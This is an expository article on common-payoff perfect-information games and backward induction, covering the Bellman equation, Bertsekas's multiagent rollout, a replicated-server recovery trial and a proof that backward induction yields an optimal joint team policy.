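# Common-Payoff Perfect-Information Games as Models of Cooperative Planning, and Their Solution by Backward Induction

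## Shared-reward games drawn as trees, and the Bellman equation

A common-payoff perfect-information game models a team whose members decide one after another. They all receive the same reward at the end, and each member knows everything that has happened before their move. The model comes from game theory, and planners use it to work out in advance what each of several decision-makers should do in every possible situation. The usual solution method is backward induction, which starts from the last decisions, finds the best choice at each, and carries the resulting values back toward the first. When there is only one decision-maker, the same calculation is called dynamic programming, and its central formula is the Bellman equation.

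Perfect information is a strong assumption, since few real teams have it. One member may see the road while another does not. Part of the work in decentralised control (the study of systems run by several controllers without a common view of the situation) is finding out how much of the tree method still works without perfect information.

### A tree with three moves

Suppose a delivery firm has a dispatcher and a driver. The dispatcher sends the van either by the slow valley road or over a mountain pass. The pass is clear with probability one half and covered in snow otherwise. If sent over the pass, the driver sees whether it is clear on reaching its foot, then either continues or turns back.

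| Dispatcher | Weather | Driver | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| valley | – | – | 5 |
| pass | clear | push on | 9 |
| pass | clear | turn back | 3 |
| pass | snow | push on | 0 |
| pass | snow | turn back | 3 |

Game theorists call this an *extensive-form game*, a tree that starts at a single root and branches at every move. The dispatcher and the driver are its *players*. A point where a player chooses is a *decision node*, and the branches that leave it are that player's *actions*. The dispatcher has one decision node and the driver has two, one for each kind of weather. The weather is a *chance node*, whose branches have fixed probabilities. The five endpoints are *leaves*, and each leaf has a *payoff* for every player. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, define the same object without chance nodes.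 Under *Representations of Games*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* allows chance nodes and introduces the game tree as an extension of a decision tree for a single person.

*Perfect information* means that whoever moves at a node knows the path that led there. The driver knows that the dispatcher chose the pass and whether it is snowing. Players don't have to foresee chance events, so backgammon has perfect information despite its dice. Poker does not, because some cards are hidden.

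Suppose fog hides the pass, so the driver has to commit before seeing the weather. The driver's two nodes then form one *information set*, a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, a player must make the same move at every node in the set. Always pushing on delivers 4.5 parcels on average and always turning back delivers 3, so the valley road, which delivers 5, becomes the best route. If the driver can see the weather, the average is 6, as the next few definitions will show. Perfect information is the special case in which every information set contains exactly one node.

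A *strategy* is a complete plan for one player, with an action for every node (or, under imperfect information, every information set) where that player might have to move. The dispatcher has two strategies, and the driver has four because there are two choices in clear weather and two in snow. Apt and Simon note that a strategy defined this way contains more than play requires, since it includes instructions for nodes that the player's own earlier moves have ruled out. The driver's strategy also includes a plan for snow on the pass even when the dispatcher picks the valley.

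A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium, the dispatcher chooses the pass, and the driver pushes on in clear weather and turns back in snow. This delivers ½ × 9 + ½ × 3 = 6 parcels on average. In another, the dispatcher chooses the valley and the driver plans to turn back whatever the weather. If the dispatcher alone switched to the pass, deliveries would fall from 5 parcels to 3, and the driver alone can't change the result because the van never goes to the pass. The second equilibrium therefore delivers one parcel fewer on average than the first, even though the dispatcher and driver want the same thing.

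One can exclude such cases by looking at parts of the tree. A *subgame* is everything from some node onward, treated as a game in its own right, such as the driver's choice in clear weather. (If an information set contains several nodes, a subgame must include all of them or none.) A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Any combination in which the driver always turns back fails this test, because in clear weather pushing on delivers 9 parcels and turning back delivers only 3. In the delivery tree, only the six-parcel plan is subgame-perfect.

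Textbooks motivate subgame perfection with threats. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, uses a Cold War example in which the United States threatens a nuclear reply to a Soviet attack on Western Europe. In one Nash equilibrium, the threat works and the Soviets do not attack. But once an attack has come, the Americans do better with a conventional defence, so they would not carry out the threat. Teammates don't threaten each other, so in a team game subgame perfection instead rules out plans that choose badly at positions the team never reaches and that keep the team from reaching them. Kamiński also gives an example of an unreasonable equilibrium that involves no threat, which supports using the definition this way.

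Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria directly. In Apt and Simon's version, one picks a node whose children are all leaves, chooses the child that is best for the player who moves there, writes that child's payoffs on the node, deletes the children, and repeats until only the root is left. They prove that the runs of this procedure, with ties broken in every possible way, produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. At a chance node, one averages the children's payoffs instead of choosing a child. In the delivery tree, the driver's nodes receive 9 and 3, the chance node receives their average of 6, and the dispatcher compares this with the 5 from the valley.

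### One payoff for everybody

The table needs only one column of payoffs because both employees care only about the number of parcels. In a game with a *common payoff*, all players receive the same payoff at each leaf. If the firm paid the driver by the hour, each leaf would need two numbers, and the best plan for the driver might not be best for the other employee. With a common payoff, we can rank all combinations of strategies on a single scale, and an *optimal* combination is one with the highest expected payoff for every player.

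An optimal combination of strategies is always a Nash equilibrium, since a player who gained by switching would raise the team's payoff above its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal, as the valley road shows. Apt and Simon prove that all subgame-perfect equilibria of a finite game (again without chance nodes) give the same payoffs if, whenever one player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, with the others' strategies fixed, everybody else is indifferent too. Common-payoff games meet this condition because all players receive the same payoff. Showing that this payoff is also the most the team can get requires a separate proof.

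Sharing a payoff also removes a well-known objection to backward induction, which comes from dividing the payoffs. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and the total payoff grows as they continue. In the six-move version that Apt and Simon discuss, stopping at once gives the first player 1 and the second 0, while continuing to the end gives them 6 and 5. Under backward induction the first player still stops at once, because at every node the mover does slightly better by stopping than by letting the other player stop next. People in experiments often continue instead, and Kamiński reports that games of this sort greatly reduced the method's appeal. If both players received the sum of the two amounts, the sums along the tree would be 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 11, so neither would ever want to stop, and backward induction would lead them to 11.

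"Cooperative game theory", despite its name, is a different subject from this one. It goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and studies what each coalition of players could secure for itself and how its members might divide the proceeds, whereas a team with a common payoff has nothing to divide. Models that follow the choices of individual decision-makers are, as Osborne (2005) remarks, "sometimes called 'noncooperative'". By that convention, the delivery firm is playing a noncooperative game even though its staff agree about everything.

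### The Bellman equation for one decision-maker

A *Markov decision process* describes a single decision-maker who acts over a number of *stages*, or time steps. At each stage, the decision-maker observes the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, and collects a reward $r(s,a)$. The process then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *decision rule* assigns an action to every state at one stage, and a *policy* is a list of decision rules, one for each stage.

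Let there be $T$ stages, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, and write $V_t(s)$ for the largest expected total reward that anyone can collect from stage $t$ onward, starting in state $s$. The finite-horizon Bellman equation is

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_T(s)=0.$$

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Since $V_T$ is known, one can compute $V_{T-1}$, $V_{T-2}$, and so on back to the start. Choosing an action that attains the maximum at each state gives the policy.

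A lottery that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875, and that Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, brings back to light, makes a convenient example. Four tickets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. A person draws one, looks at it, and may either keep it or give it up and draw from the other three. Keeping a ticket earns its value and ends the process; drawing again earns nothing in itself. The last step comes first:

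| First ticket | Keep it | Draw again (average of the other three) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

So the best plan is to redraw after a 1 or a 2 and keep a 3 or a 4. The first ticket is equally likely to be any of the four, so the expected value before the first draw is the average of the last column, 38/12, or about 3.17 pounds. Without the option to redraw, it would be 2.5 pounds.

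With three draws, the value rises to 85/24, about 3.54. It also becomes better to draw again after a first ticket of 3 than to keep it, because there is now more time to recover from bad luck. The ticket in hand is no longer enough to serve as the state. Someone who holds the 2 with one draw left should expect 3.5 from that draw if the 1 has gone, but only 2.5 if the 3 has gone, so the state must also include which tickets are gone. This is easy to add for a lottery, but when the members of a team have seen different things, deciding what the state should be is a large part of the problem.

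A Markov decision process is also a tree, with one player's decision nodes alternating with chance nodes, and the Bellman equation is backward induction on that tree. The equation can save calculation because different sequences of moves can lead to the same state. In a lottery with four draws, for example, taking the 1, then the 2, then the 3 leads to the same position as taking the 2, then the 1, then the 3. The tree has a separate node for each order, but the Bellman equation needs only one calculation for both. Weisstein, in *Dynamic Programming*, includes this reuse of stored answers in the definition of the method. If all players share the payoff, the maximum at a decision node does not depend on whose node it is, so the single-player equation can also be used for a team.

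### Who used backward induction first

Many textbooks credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the article and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo allowed games to go on forever, which leaves no last move to start from. He was mainly concerned with how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win, and argued that if a winning position came up twice, the player could have made the later move on the earlier occasion and won sooner. Schwalbe and Walker also reject a similar claim made for László Kalmár's paper of 1928–29, and write that the first proof by backward induction "seems to be" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Kamiński calls the method's origins "unclear" and sees it as implicit in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on competing firms. But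 Cayley's solution to the lottery is older than all of these, and Ferguson plainly identifies it as backward induction. These accounts are compatible if one separates problems where one person plays against chance, for which Cayley has the best claim, from games between players, for which von Neumann and Morgenstern have the best claim to an explicit general procedure.

Harold Kuhn gave a general definition of the extensive form, including information sets, in 1953. He also clarified von Neumann's very complicated treatment of backward induction. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965.

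Several people outside game theory developed backward induction independently in the 1940s. Rust (2006), in *Dynamic Programming*, lists Pierre Massé, who worked on reservoir management, and Abraham Wald, who worked on when to stop collecting data, though he finds backward induction less obvious in Wald's work than in a 1949 paper by Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. According to Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action*, Massé did not know of Wald's work in 1944, and Arrow and his colleagues had still not seen Massé's in 1950. Richard Bellman recognised that these problems were all of one kind. He began studying multistage decisions at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1949, coined the name "dynamic programming", and published the book of that title in 1957. His *principle of optimality* holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for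 the state it led to. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Dreyfus's collection of passages from Bellman's autobiography, includes his reply to a colleague who objected that the principle was not rigorous: "Of course not. It's not even precise." It also includes Bellman's account of slowly realising that the goal in a control problem is to find a policy, which names an action for every state and every amount of time remaining.

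In economics, Jacob Marschak, who had worked with Arrow on inventories, and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, meaning organisations whose members share one payoff but hold different information. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) sets out this theory. Because the members do not all know what has happened so far, their decisions generally cannot be drawn as a simple tree like the delivery firm's.

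Planning for a team by backward induction therefore raises three questions. How can the team's problem be written as a tree when its members may act at the same moment? Why is the resulting plan the best the team could have made, given that a team can settle into an equilibrium as poor as the valley road? What happens to the method when the players know different things?

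## Turning a fully observed team problem into a tree

The dispatcher and the driver moved in turn, so their problem was already a tree. But the members of many teams act simultaneously. Suppose two removal workers each hold one end of a piano and must pull at the same moment, each toward either door A or door B. Getting the piano through door A is worth 10, and getting it through door B is worth 6. If they pull in different directions, the piano stays where it is.

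| | Player 2 pulls toward A | Player 2 pulls toward B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 pulls toward A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Player 1 pulls toward B** | 0 | 6 |

Both workers see the piano and the doors, but neither sees the other's choice before making their own. As it stands, the game tree has an information set with two nodes, because player 2 can't tell which way player 1 has gone. To get a tree with perfect information, a planner can pretend that the workers choose one after the other.

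### One turn per player

In a fully observed team problem, all $n$ players see the state $s$. Player $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the *joint action* is the list $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The reward $r(s,a)$ and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are as before, but now depend on the joint action.

1. Put the players in a fixed order, and let player 1 move at the node for $s$.
2. Draw a branch for each of player 1's actions. The branch for $a_1$ leads to a node $(s,a_1)$, where player 2 moves.
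3. Carry on in this way until player $n$ moves at $(s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$, knowing everything the others have chosen in this stage.
4. Player $n$'s choice completes the joint action, so write the reward $r(s,a)$ on that branch. The earlier branches carry a reward of zero.
5. Add a chance node with one branch for each possible next state, and start the next stage there with player 1. After the last stage, end in a leaf.

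One can leave the rewards on the branches or add them up along each path and write the total at the leaf. Both methods give the same totals. Any discount on later rewards applies once per stage, not once per turn.

*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) uses this construction, which goes back to a 1996 book by Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. The construction doesn't change the problem, because the team can choose the same joint actions in both versions and each joint action has the same consequences.

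That argument leans on the common payoff. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match. Apt and Simon draw it as a tree in which player 1 moves first, and player 2, having seen the coin, can always win. Swap the order and player 1 can always win, so the order decides a game that was even when both moved together. Teammates have no reason to exploit what they see. For two players with a common payoff,

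$$\max_{(a_1,a_2)} r(s,a_1,a_2)=\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2} r(s,a_1,a_2)=\max_{a_2}\max_{a_1} r(s,a_1,a_2),$$

and the piano game is worth 10 whoever goes first.

### Acting together without watching each other

A solution of the tree tells player 2 what to do after each choice by player 1, but on the count of three player 2 has seen no choice. The remedy is to work it out beforehand. Write player 1's decision rule as $\pi_1(s)$ and player 2's as $\pi_2(s,a_1)$. Substituting one into the other gives

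$$\hat\pi_2(s)=\pi_2\big(s,\pi_1(s)\big),\qquad \hat\pi_3(s)=\pi_3\big(s,\pi_1(s),\hat\pi_2(s)\big),$$

and so on down the order. Each composed rule depends only on the state, so all the players can act at the same moment.

In the piano game, the tree's solution is for player 1 to pick A and player 2 to copy player 1. Composing these gives the policy "both pick A". This policy omits player 2's instruction to answer B with B, although that instruction matters for the equilibria of the tree. The tree gives player 2 four rules where the original game had two actions, but as Bertsekas points out, the additional rules make no new policies possible, since every combination of them composes into a policy of the original problem.

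The two versions of the plan are worth the same only if everybody sticks to it. If player 1 pulls toward B by mistake, a player 2 who was watching could follow, but one who relies on the composed rule pulls toward A.

Every player must also see the state, because player 2 needs it to work out $\pi_1(s)$. If player 1 acted on something player 2 couldn't see, the substitution would fail. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024), Peralez, Delage and colleagues handle such teams by choosing whole decision rules in sequence instead of single actions.

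The players also need to follow the same plan, which they may not do if each plans alone. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) describes teams like this one as *multiagent Markov decision processes*, which are Markov decision processes with joint actions and the same reward for every player. Since every player sees the state and knows the model, each could solve the whole problem separately and carry out their own part of the solution. This works for the piano because (A,A) is the only optimal choice. But if door B were widened so that (B,B) also gave a reward of 10, player 1 might choose (A,A) while player 2 chose (B,B). Both plans would be optimal, but the players would receive nothing because they followed different ones. If each player tossed a coin to choose between the two plans, their average reward would be 5.

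Boutilier considers both conventions imposed on the players and ways for players to learn to coordinate. A convention can be very simple. If the workers agree on who comes first in the tree and agree to break ties alphabetically, they can solve the problem separately and still reach the same plan.

### Two trips with a trolley

Now the workers make two trips with a trolley. As before, a trip is worth 10 through door A, 6 through door B, and nothing if the workers split up. But door A has a step, and taking the trolley over it on the first trip cracks the trolley with probability ¾. Nothing else damages it. If the trolley is cracked, the second trip is worth only 2 through door A and 4 through door B. The state is either "sound" or "cracked", and the trolley starts sound.

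The calculation starts from the second trip. Each row below is a node where player 2 moves, knowing the state of the trolley and player 1's choice.

| Trip | State and player 1's choice | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | sound, A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | sound, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | cracked, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | cracked, B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First | sound, A | 10 + ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 4 = 15.5 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 15.5 |
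| First | sound, B | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 16 |

For the second trip, player 1 picks A if the trolley is sound and B if it is cracked, so a sound trolley is worth 10 and a cracked one 4. With these values in the rows for the first trip, player 1 picks B there, because 16 is more than 15.5. The best plan is door B first and door A second, although door A gives a higher payoff on any single trip with a sound trolley.

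In the full tree, the second trip can begin at five different places. The workers may have gone through door A and cracked the trolley, gone through door A without cracking it, gone through door B, or split up in either of two ways. The trolley is sound in four of these cases, and how it got through the first trip doesn't affect what the workers can still earn. We can therefore merge the four subtrees that follow into one, which cuts the number of decision nodes from 18 to 9.

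After merging, the diagram is no longer strictly a tree, since paths that split can meet again. It is a Markov decision process whose states are pairs: a state of the original problem and a partial joint action. If $V_t^i$ is the value once $i$ players have chosen, then

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a_1}V_t^1(s,a_1),\qquad V_t^i(s,a_1,\dots,a_i)=\max_{a_{i+1}}V_t^{i+1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{i+1}),$$

$$V_t^n(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

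where the middle equation holds for $i$ from 1 to $n-1$. Substituting each line into the one before it gives back the ordinary Bellman equation, with a joint action in place of a single one.

### Ten players with five actions each

The conversion replaces one large choice with several small ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of joint actions. If each of $n$ players has $|U|$ actions, the tree for a single stage ends in $|U|^n$ branches. With 10 players and 5 actions each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, branches. Each decision compares only five options, but backward induction has to make that comparison at 2,441,406 nodes. Merging paths doesn't help within a stage, because each joint action may have its own reward.

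Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, also treat the team as one large Markov decision process over joint actions. They assume the process is factored, meaning that each part of the state depends directly on only a few others, and they exploit this structure by approximating the value as a sum of simpler functions.

Another approach is a less thorough search that starts from some joint action. Player 1 tries all five alternatives while the other nine players' actions stay fixed, and keeps the best one. The other players then do the same in turn. One pass takes 5 × 10 = 50 evaluations.

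### Improving a plan one player at a time

Bertsekas builds a planning method on such passes. It starts from a *base policy* $\mu$, which may be any rule of thumb that says what each player does in each state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward if the team plays the joint action $a$ now and follows the base policy from the next stage on. One can estimate it by simulating the future many times and averaging. In the state the team is actually in, the players then choose in order:

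$$\tilde a_1\in\arg\max_{a_1}Q\big(s,a_1,\mu_2(s),\dots,\mu_n(s)\big),\qquad \tilde a_2\in\arg\max_{a_2}Q\big(s,\tilde a_1,a_2,\mu_3(s),\dots,\mu_n(s)\big),$$

and so on. Players who have already chosen keep their new actions, and players still to come are assumed to follow the base policy. Bertsekas calls this *multiagent rollout*. Ordinary rollout maximises $Q$ over all joint actions at once. The artificial states $(s,a_1)$, $(s,a_1,a_2)$ and so on cost little here, because the method only looks at the ones it passes through.

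Bertsekas proves that, with exact values of $Q$, the resulting policy is never worse than the base policy, whatever the state and stage. For two players, the core of the proof is one line:

$$Q(s,\tilde a_1,\tilde a_2)\ \ge\ Q\big(s,\tilde a_1,\mu_2(s)\big)\ \ge\ Q\big(s,\mu_1(s),\mu_2(s)\big).$$

Each player's old action is among the alternatives, so no replacement can lower the value. Induction from the last stage backward extends this to the whole policy. The theorem gives no bound on the distance from the optimum.

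In one of Bertsekas's examples, a team of spiders chases a fly that moves at random on a grid. Each spider has up to five moves, and the base policy sends every spider along the shortest path to the fly. In sample computations, multiagent rollout did about as well as ordinary rollout, and both did much better than the base policy. The spiders tended to surround the fly instead of heading straight for it. A smaller example has two spiders and two motionless flies on a line. The base policy sends each spider to the nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. With multiagent rollout, the spider that would arrive second turns toward the other fly, and the resulting moves are optimal.

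Each player has to know what the earlier players chose. Bertsekas shows why with two players whose shared cost is 0 if their actions differ, 1 if both play 0, and 2 if both play 1. Under the base policy, both play 0. If each player expects the other to stay at 0, both switch to 1 and the cost rises from 1 to 2. If player 2 instead knows that player 1 has switched, player 2 stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0.

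### When no single change helps

In the piano example, the base policy might be (B,B), which is worth 6. If player 1 switched to A while player 2 still pulled toward B, the team would earn 0, so player 1 stays with B. Player 2 then makes the same comparison and also stays. Another pass changes nothing, so the team never reaches the payoff of 10.

Backward induction on the same tree avoids this problem because it values player 1's choice of A by player 2's best response, which gives 10, whereas rollout values it by player 2's old action, which gives 0. Using old actions lets rollout reduce the number of evaluations from 9,765,625 to 50, but can also make it miss the team's optimum.

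Bertsekas calls a policy *agent-by-agent optimal* if no player can improve it while the others' policies stay fixed. In team theory, the usual term is *person-by-person optimal*, and with a common payoff it is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. Like the valley-road plan, (B,B) is an equilibrium but not the optimum. The result of the passes can depend on the order in which the players update. From (A,B), where the payoff is 0, if player 1 goes first, player 1 switches to B and the team stays at (B,B), with a payoff of 6. If player 2 goes first, player 2 switches to A and the team reaches (A,A), with a payoff of 10.

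Repeating rollout, with each improved policy as the next base policy, is a form of *policy iteration*. Bertsekas proves that for a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, this method stops after finitely many rounds at an agent-by-agent optimal policy if players keep their current action whenever it ties for best.

*Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020) obtains a similar result without fully evaluating each policy. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated values alongside the current policy. Player 1 updates its action in every state by a one-step Bellman calculation, which also gives new value estimates, and player 2 then does the same using those estimates. After finitely many rounds the algorithm settles on an agent-by-agent optimal policy, and from then on each round multiplies the error in the estimates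 by at most the discount factor.

The proof assumes that no two policies have exactly the same values in every state. Bertsekas has no counterexample without this assumption but doubts that it can easily be dropped. The assumption is easy to violate, as in the piano game, where (A,B) and (B,A) both have a payoff of 0.

Agent-by-agent optimality can be a very weak condition. If the players' actions must add up to a fixed total, as when they divide a budget, no player can change their action alone without breaking the constraint, so every feasible policy is agent-by-agent optimal. One remedy is to occasionally let randomly chosen groups of players change their actions together, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the group.

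Bertsekas (2021), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describes another method, which does converge to an optimal policy. It runs policy iteration on the converted problem itself, with a rule for every partial joint action. In the piano game, suppose player 1 starts with B and player 2 with "B whatever player 1 does". In the first round, player 2 improves the response to A, even though player 1 isn't choosing A. That raises the value of A from 0 to 10, and in the next round player 1 switches to A. However, the planner must again store a value for every partial joint action, which the one-player passes avoided.

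### A trial on failing servers

Planners still use the method. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies one-at-a-time rollout to teams of robots, because the number of joint actions would otherwise grow too fast. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) gives detailed figures for a team of controllers. An online service runs on $N$ copies of the same program, called replicas, and each replica's controller decides at every step whether to restart it. A fault in one replica can make faults in others more likely. Restarting a healthy replica wastes effort, leaving a faulty one running does harm, and the service gets worse if too many are faulty or restarting at the same time.

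The controllers can't see directly which replicas are faulty, but they share a single estimate of the probability of each combination of faults given all the alerts so far. This estimate serves as the fully observed state. Each controller has two options, so there are $2^N$ joint actions. With 30 replicas, that is more than a billion joint actions, while one pass over the controllers takes 60 evaluations. The base policy restarts a replica once the probability that it is faulty exceeds 0.9.

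Hammar and Li simulated the system with a moderate penalty for disrupting the service and then with a much heavier one, which makes coordination more important. Lower costs are better.

| Disruption penalty | Replicas | How the controllers choose | Cost of base policy | Cost with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 7 | all at once | 56.8 | 38.2 |
| moderate | 30 | one at a time | 139.3 | 127.8 |
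| heavy | 7 | all at once | 288.7 | 86.7 |
| heavy | 15 | one at a time | 311.4 | 179.3 |
| heavy | 70 | in parallel, guessing that the others follow the base policy | 413.2 | 590.6 |

Choosing all at once became slow beyond about 8 replicas, while the time for choosing one at a time grew almost in proportion to the number of replicas. Rollout lowered the cost in every row except the last, by between about 8 per cent (30 replicas, moderate penalty) and about 70 per cent (7 replicas, heavy penalty). At sizes where Hammar and Li could run both methods, the costs were comparable, although their theoretical guarantee is weaker for the one-at-a-time method.

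The last row shows the uncoordinated switching of the two-player example on a larger scale. To save time, all 70 controllers chose in parallel, each assuming that the others would follow the base policy, and the cost rose by 43 per cent. A likely reason is that too many of them restarted their replicas at once. Hammar and Li then trained a neural network to imitate the one-at-a-time choices, and the controllers used its predictions instead of the base policy to anticipate what the others would do. The controllers still chose in parallel, but the cost fell below that of the base policy.

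## Backward induction and why it gives an optimal joint policy

Backward induction, unlike one-at-a-time rollout, evaluates each choice by the best payoff that can follow it. On a finite tree with perfect information and a common payoff, this guarantees an optimal joint policy.

### The procedure on a small tree

The function below takes a node and returns its value, after calling itself on every node underneath.

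```
SOLVE(v):
    if v is a leaf:
        return the team's payoff at v
    for each child w of v:
        value(w) := SOLVE(w)
    if v is a chance node:
        return the sum of probability(w) × value(w) over all children w
    choice(v) := a child w with the largest value(w)
    return value(choice(v))
```

Calling it on the root gives the value of the whole tree, and the recorded choices form a joint policy.

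For example, suppose that in the piano tree, where player 2 sees player 1's choice of door, the payoff of 10 for door A is an average. The hall behind the door is clear with probability ¾, which gives a payoff of 12. Otherwise a cupboard blocks the hall, and player 1 chooses between waiting until somebody moves it, for a payoff of 4, and taking the piano back, for a payoff of 2.

| Node | Who moves | Options | Value | Choice |
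|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall blocked | player 1 | wait 4, take it back 2 | 4 | wait |
| both chose A | chance | ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 4 | 10 | – |
| player 1 chose A | player 2 | A 10, B 0 | 10 | A |
| player 1 chose B | player 2 | A 0, B 6 | 6 | B |
| root | player 1 | A 10, B 6 | 10 | A |

Each player has two decision nodes with two options each, so there are 16 joint policies. Each policy has an expected payoff of 10, 9.5, 6 or 0. The two policies that achieve 10 differ only in what player 2 would do if player 1 chose B.

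### Why no joint policy does better

Let $V(v)$ be the value that the procedure gives to node $v$, and let $J^\pi(v)$ be the team's expected payoff if play starts at $v$ and everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. We claim that $J^\pi(v)\le V(v)$ for every node $v$ and every joint policy $\pi$, and that the recorded policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $J^{\pi^*}(v)=V(v)$ at every node.

The proof goes by induction on the height of a node, meaning the number of moves on the longest path from it down to a leaf. At a leaf nobody has anything to choose, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds for all the children $w$ of $v$. If $v$ is a chance node, then

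$$J^\pi(v)=\sum_w P(w)\,J^\pi(w)\ \le\ \sum_w P(w)\,V(w)=V(v).$$

If $v$ is a decision node, the policy picks some child $\pi(v)$, and

$$J^\pi(v)=J^\pi(\pi(v))\ \le\ V(\pi(v))\ \le\ \max_w V(w)=V(v).$$

For $\pi^*$ every inequality becomes an equality, because $\pi^*$ earns $V(w)$ at each child $w$ and picks the child with the largest value. That completes the proof. Randomising doesn't help the team, since a weighted average of the children's values cannot exceed the largest of them.

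The proof of optimality uses the common-payoff assumption at each decision node. The player to move picks the child that is best for that player, and this child is also best for the team because all players have the same payoff.

The equalities require perfect information. The policy $\pi^*$ may need a different action at every node, and the team can carry it out only if the mover can tell the nodes apart. In the foggy version of the delivery example, running the procedure while ignoring the fog gives a value of 6 parcels, but no plan available to the team delivers more than 5 on average. The inequalities still hold in the fog, so the procedure gives an upper bound that the team may be unable to reach.

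Backward induction's treatment of the chance node assumes that the team cares about its *expected* payoff. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares two ways a single decision-maker can choose: fixing a whole plan in advance or deciding at each node on arrival. The two approaches agree under expected utility but can differ under other criteria. Suppose the delivery firm has to use the mountain pass and scores a plan by its average number of parcels minus one and a half standard deviations. Pushing on only in clear weather delivers 9 or 3 parcels and scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, while always turning back delivers 3 for certain and scores 3. The firm therefore prefers, when planning in advance, to always turn back. But a driver who finds the pass clear faces no more uncertainty and prefers 9 parcels to 3.

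### One planner or several players

Imagine that a single planner takes over every decision node in the tree. With rewards on the branches instead of at the leaves, the value of a decision node is

$$V(v)=\max_w\big[\,r(v,w)+V(w)\,\big],$$

which is the Bellman equation with nodes as states and branches as actions, so the planner and the team get the same answer. For a single decision-maker with finitely many stages, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that backward induction gives a policy that is optimal from every state at every time, and that every such policy satisfies the backward recursion.

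Every subgame-perfect equilibrium also achieves the optimal value. Suppose such an equilibrium earns $V(w)$ at every child $w$ of a decision node $v$. The player moving at $v$ could switch to the best child, but in an equilibrium that switch can't improve the payoff, so the equilibrium must already earn at least $\max_w V(w)$. No policy earns more, so it earns exactly $V(v)$. A chance node averages the values of its children, so the equilibrium earns $V$ there too, and induction extends the result to the root. All subgame-perfect equilibria therefore have the same value, as Apt and Simon's theorem on shared indifference already implied, and that value is the most the team can get.

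Conversely, a joint policy that earns $V(v)$ at every node $v$ is subgame perfect, because $V(v)$ is the maximum over all joint policies and no player can improve on it by deviating. A policy that earns $V$ at the root may not be subgame perfect. In the example, one of the two policies worth 10 has player 2 answer B with A, which would earn 0 instead of 6 if player 1 chose B.

There is also a quick way to check a proposed policy. Apt and Simon state the *one-deviation property*: in a finite game without chance moves, a combination of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no mover can gain by changing the choice at a single node and leaving all the rest alone. With a common payoff, passing this test at every node also certifies that the policy is optimal for the team. (Chance nodes don't disturb this, by the induction above.)

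### Nash equilibria, differing payoffs and ties

A Nash equilibrium may not be optimal. In the piano tree with payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, meeting at door B is an equilibrium worth 6 if player 2 plans to choose B whatever player 1 does. Backward induction rules out this plan because, at the node where player 1 has chosen A, player 2 would earn 10 by also choosing A. The equilibrium worth 6 would still exist if door A were worth 1,000 or any larger amount, so there is no limit to how much a team can lose this way.

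Making the workers' problem a tree with perfect information matters. In the original version, both workers pull at the same moment, so the only subgame is the whole game, and "both pull toward B" is also subgame perfect.

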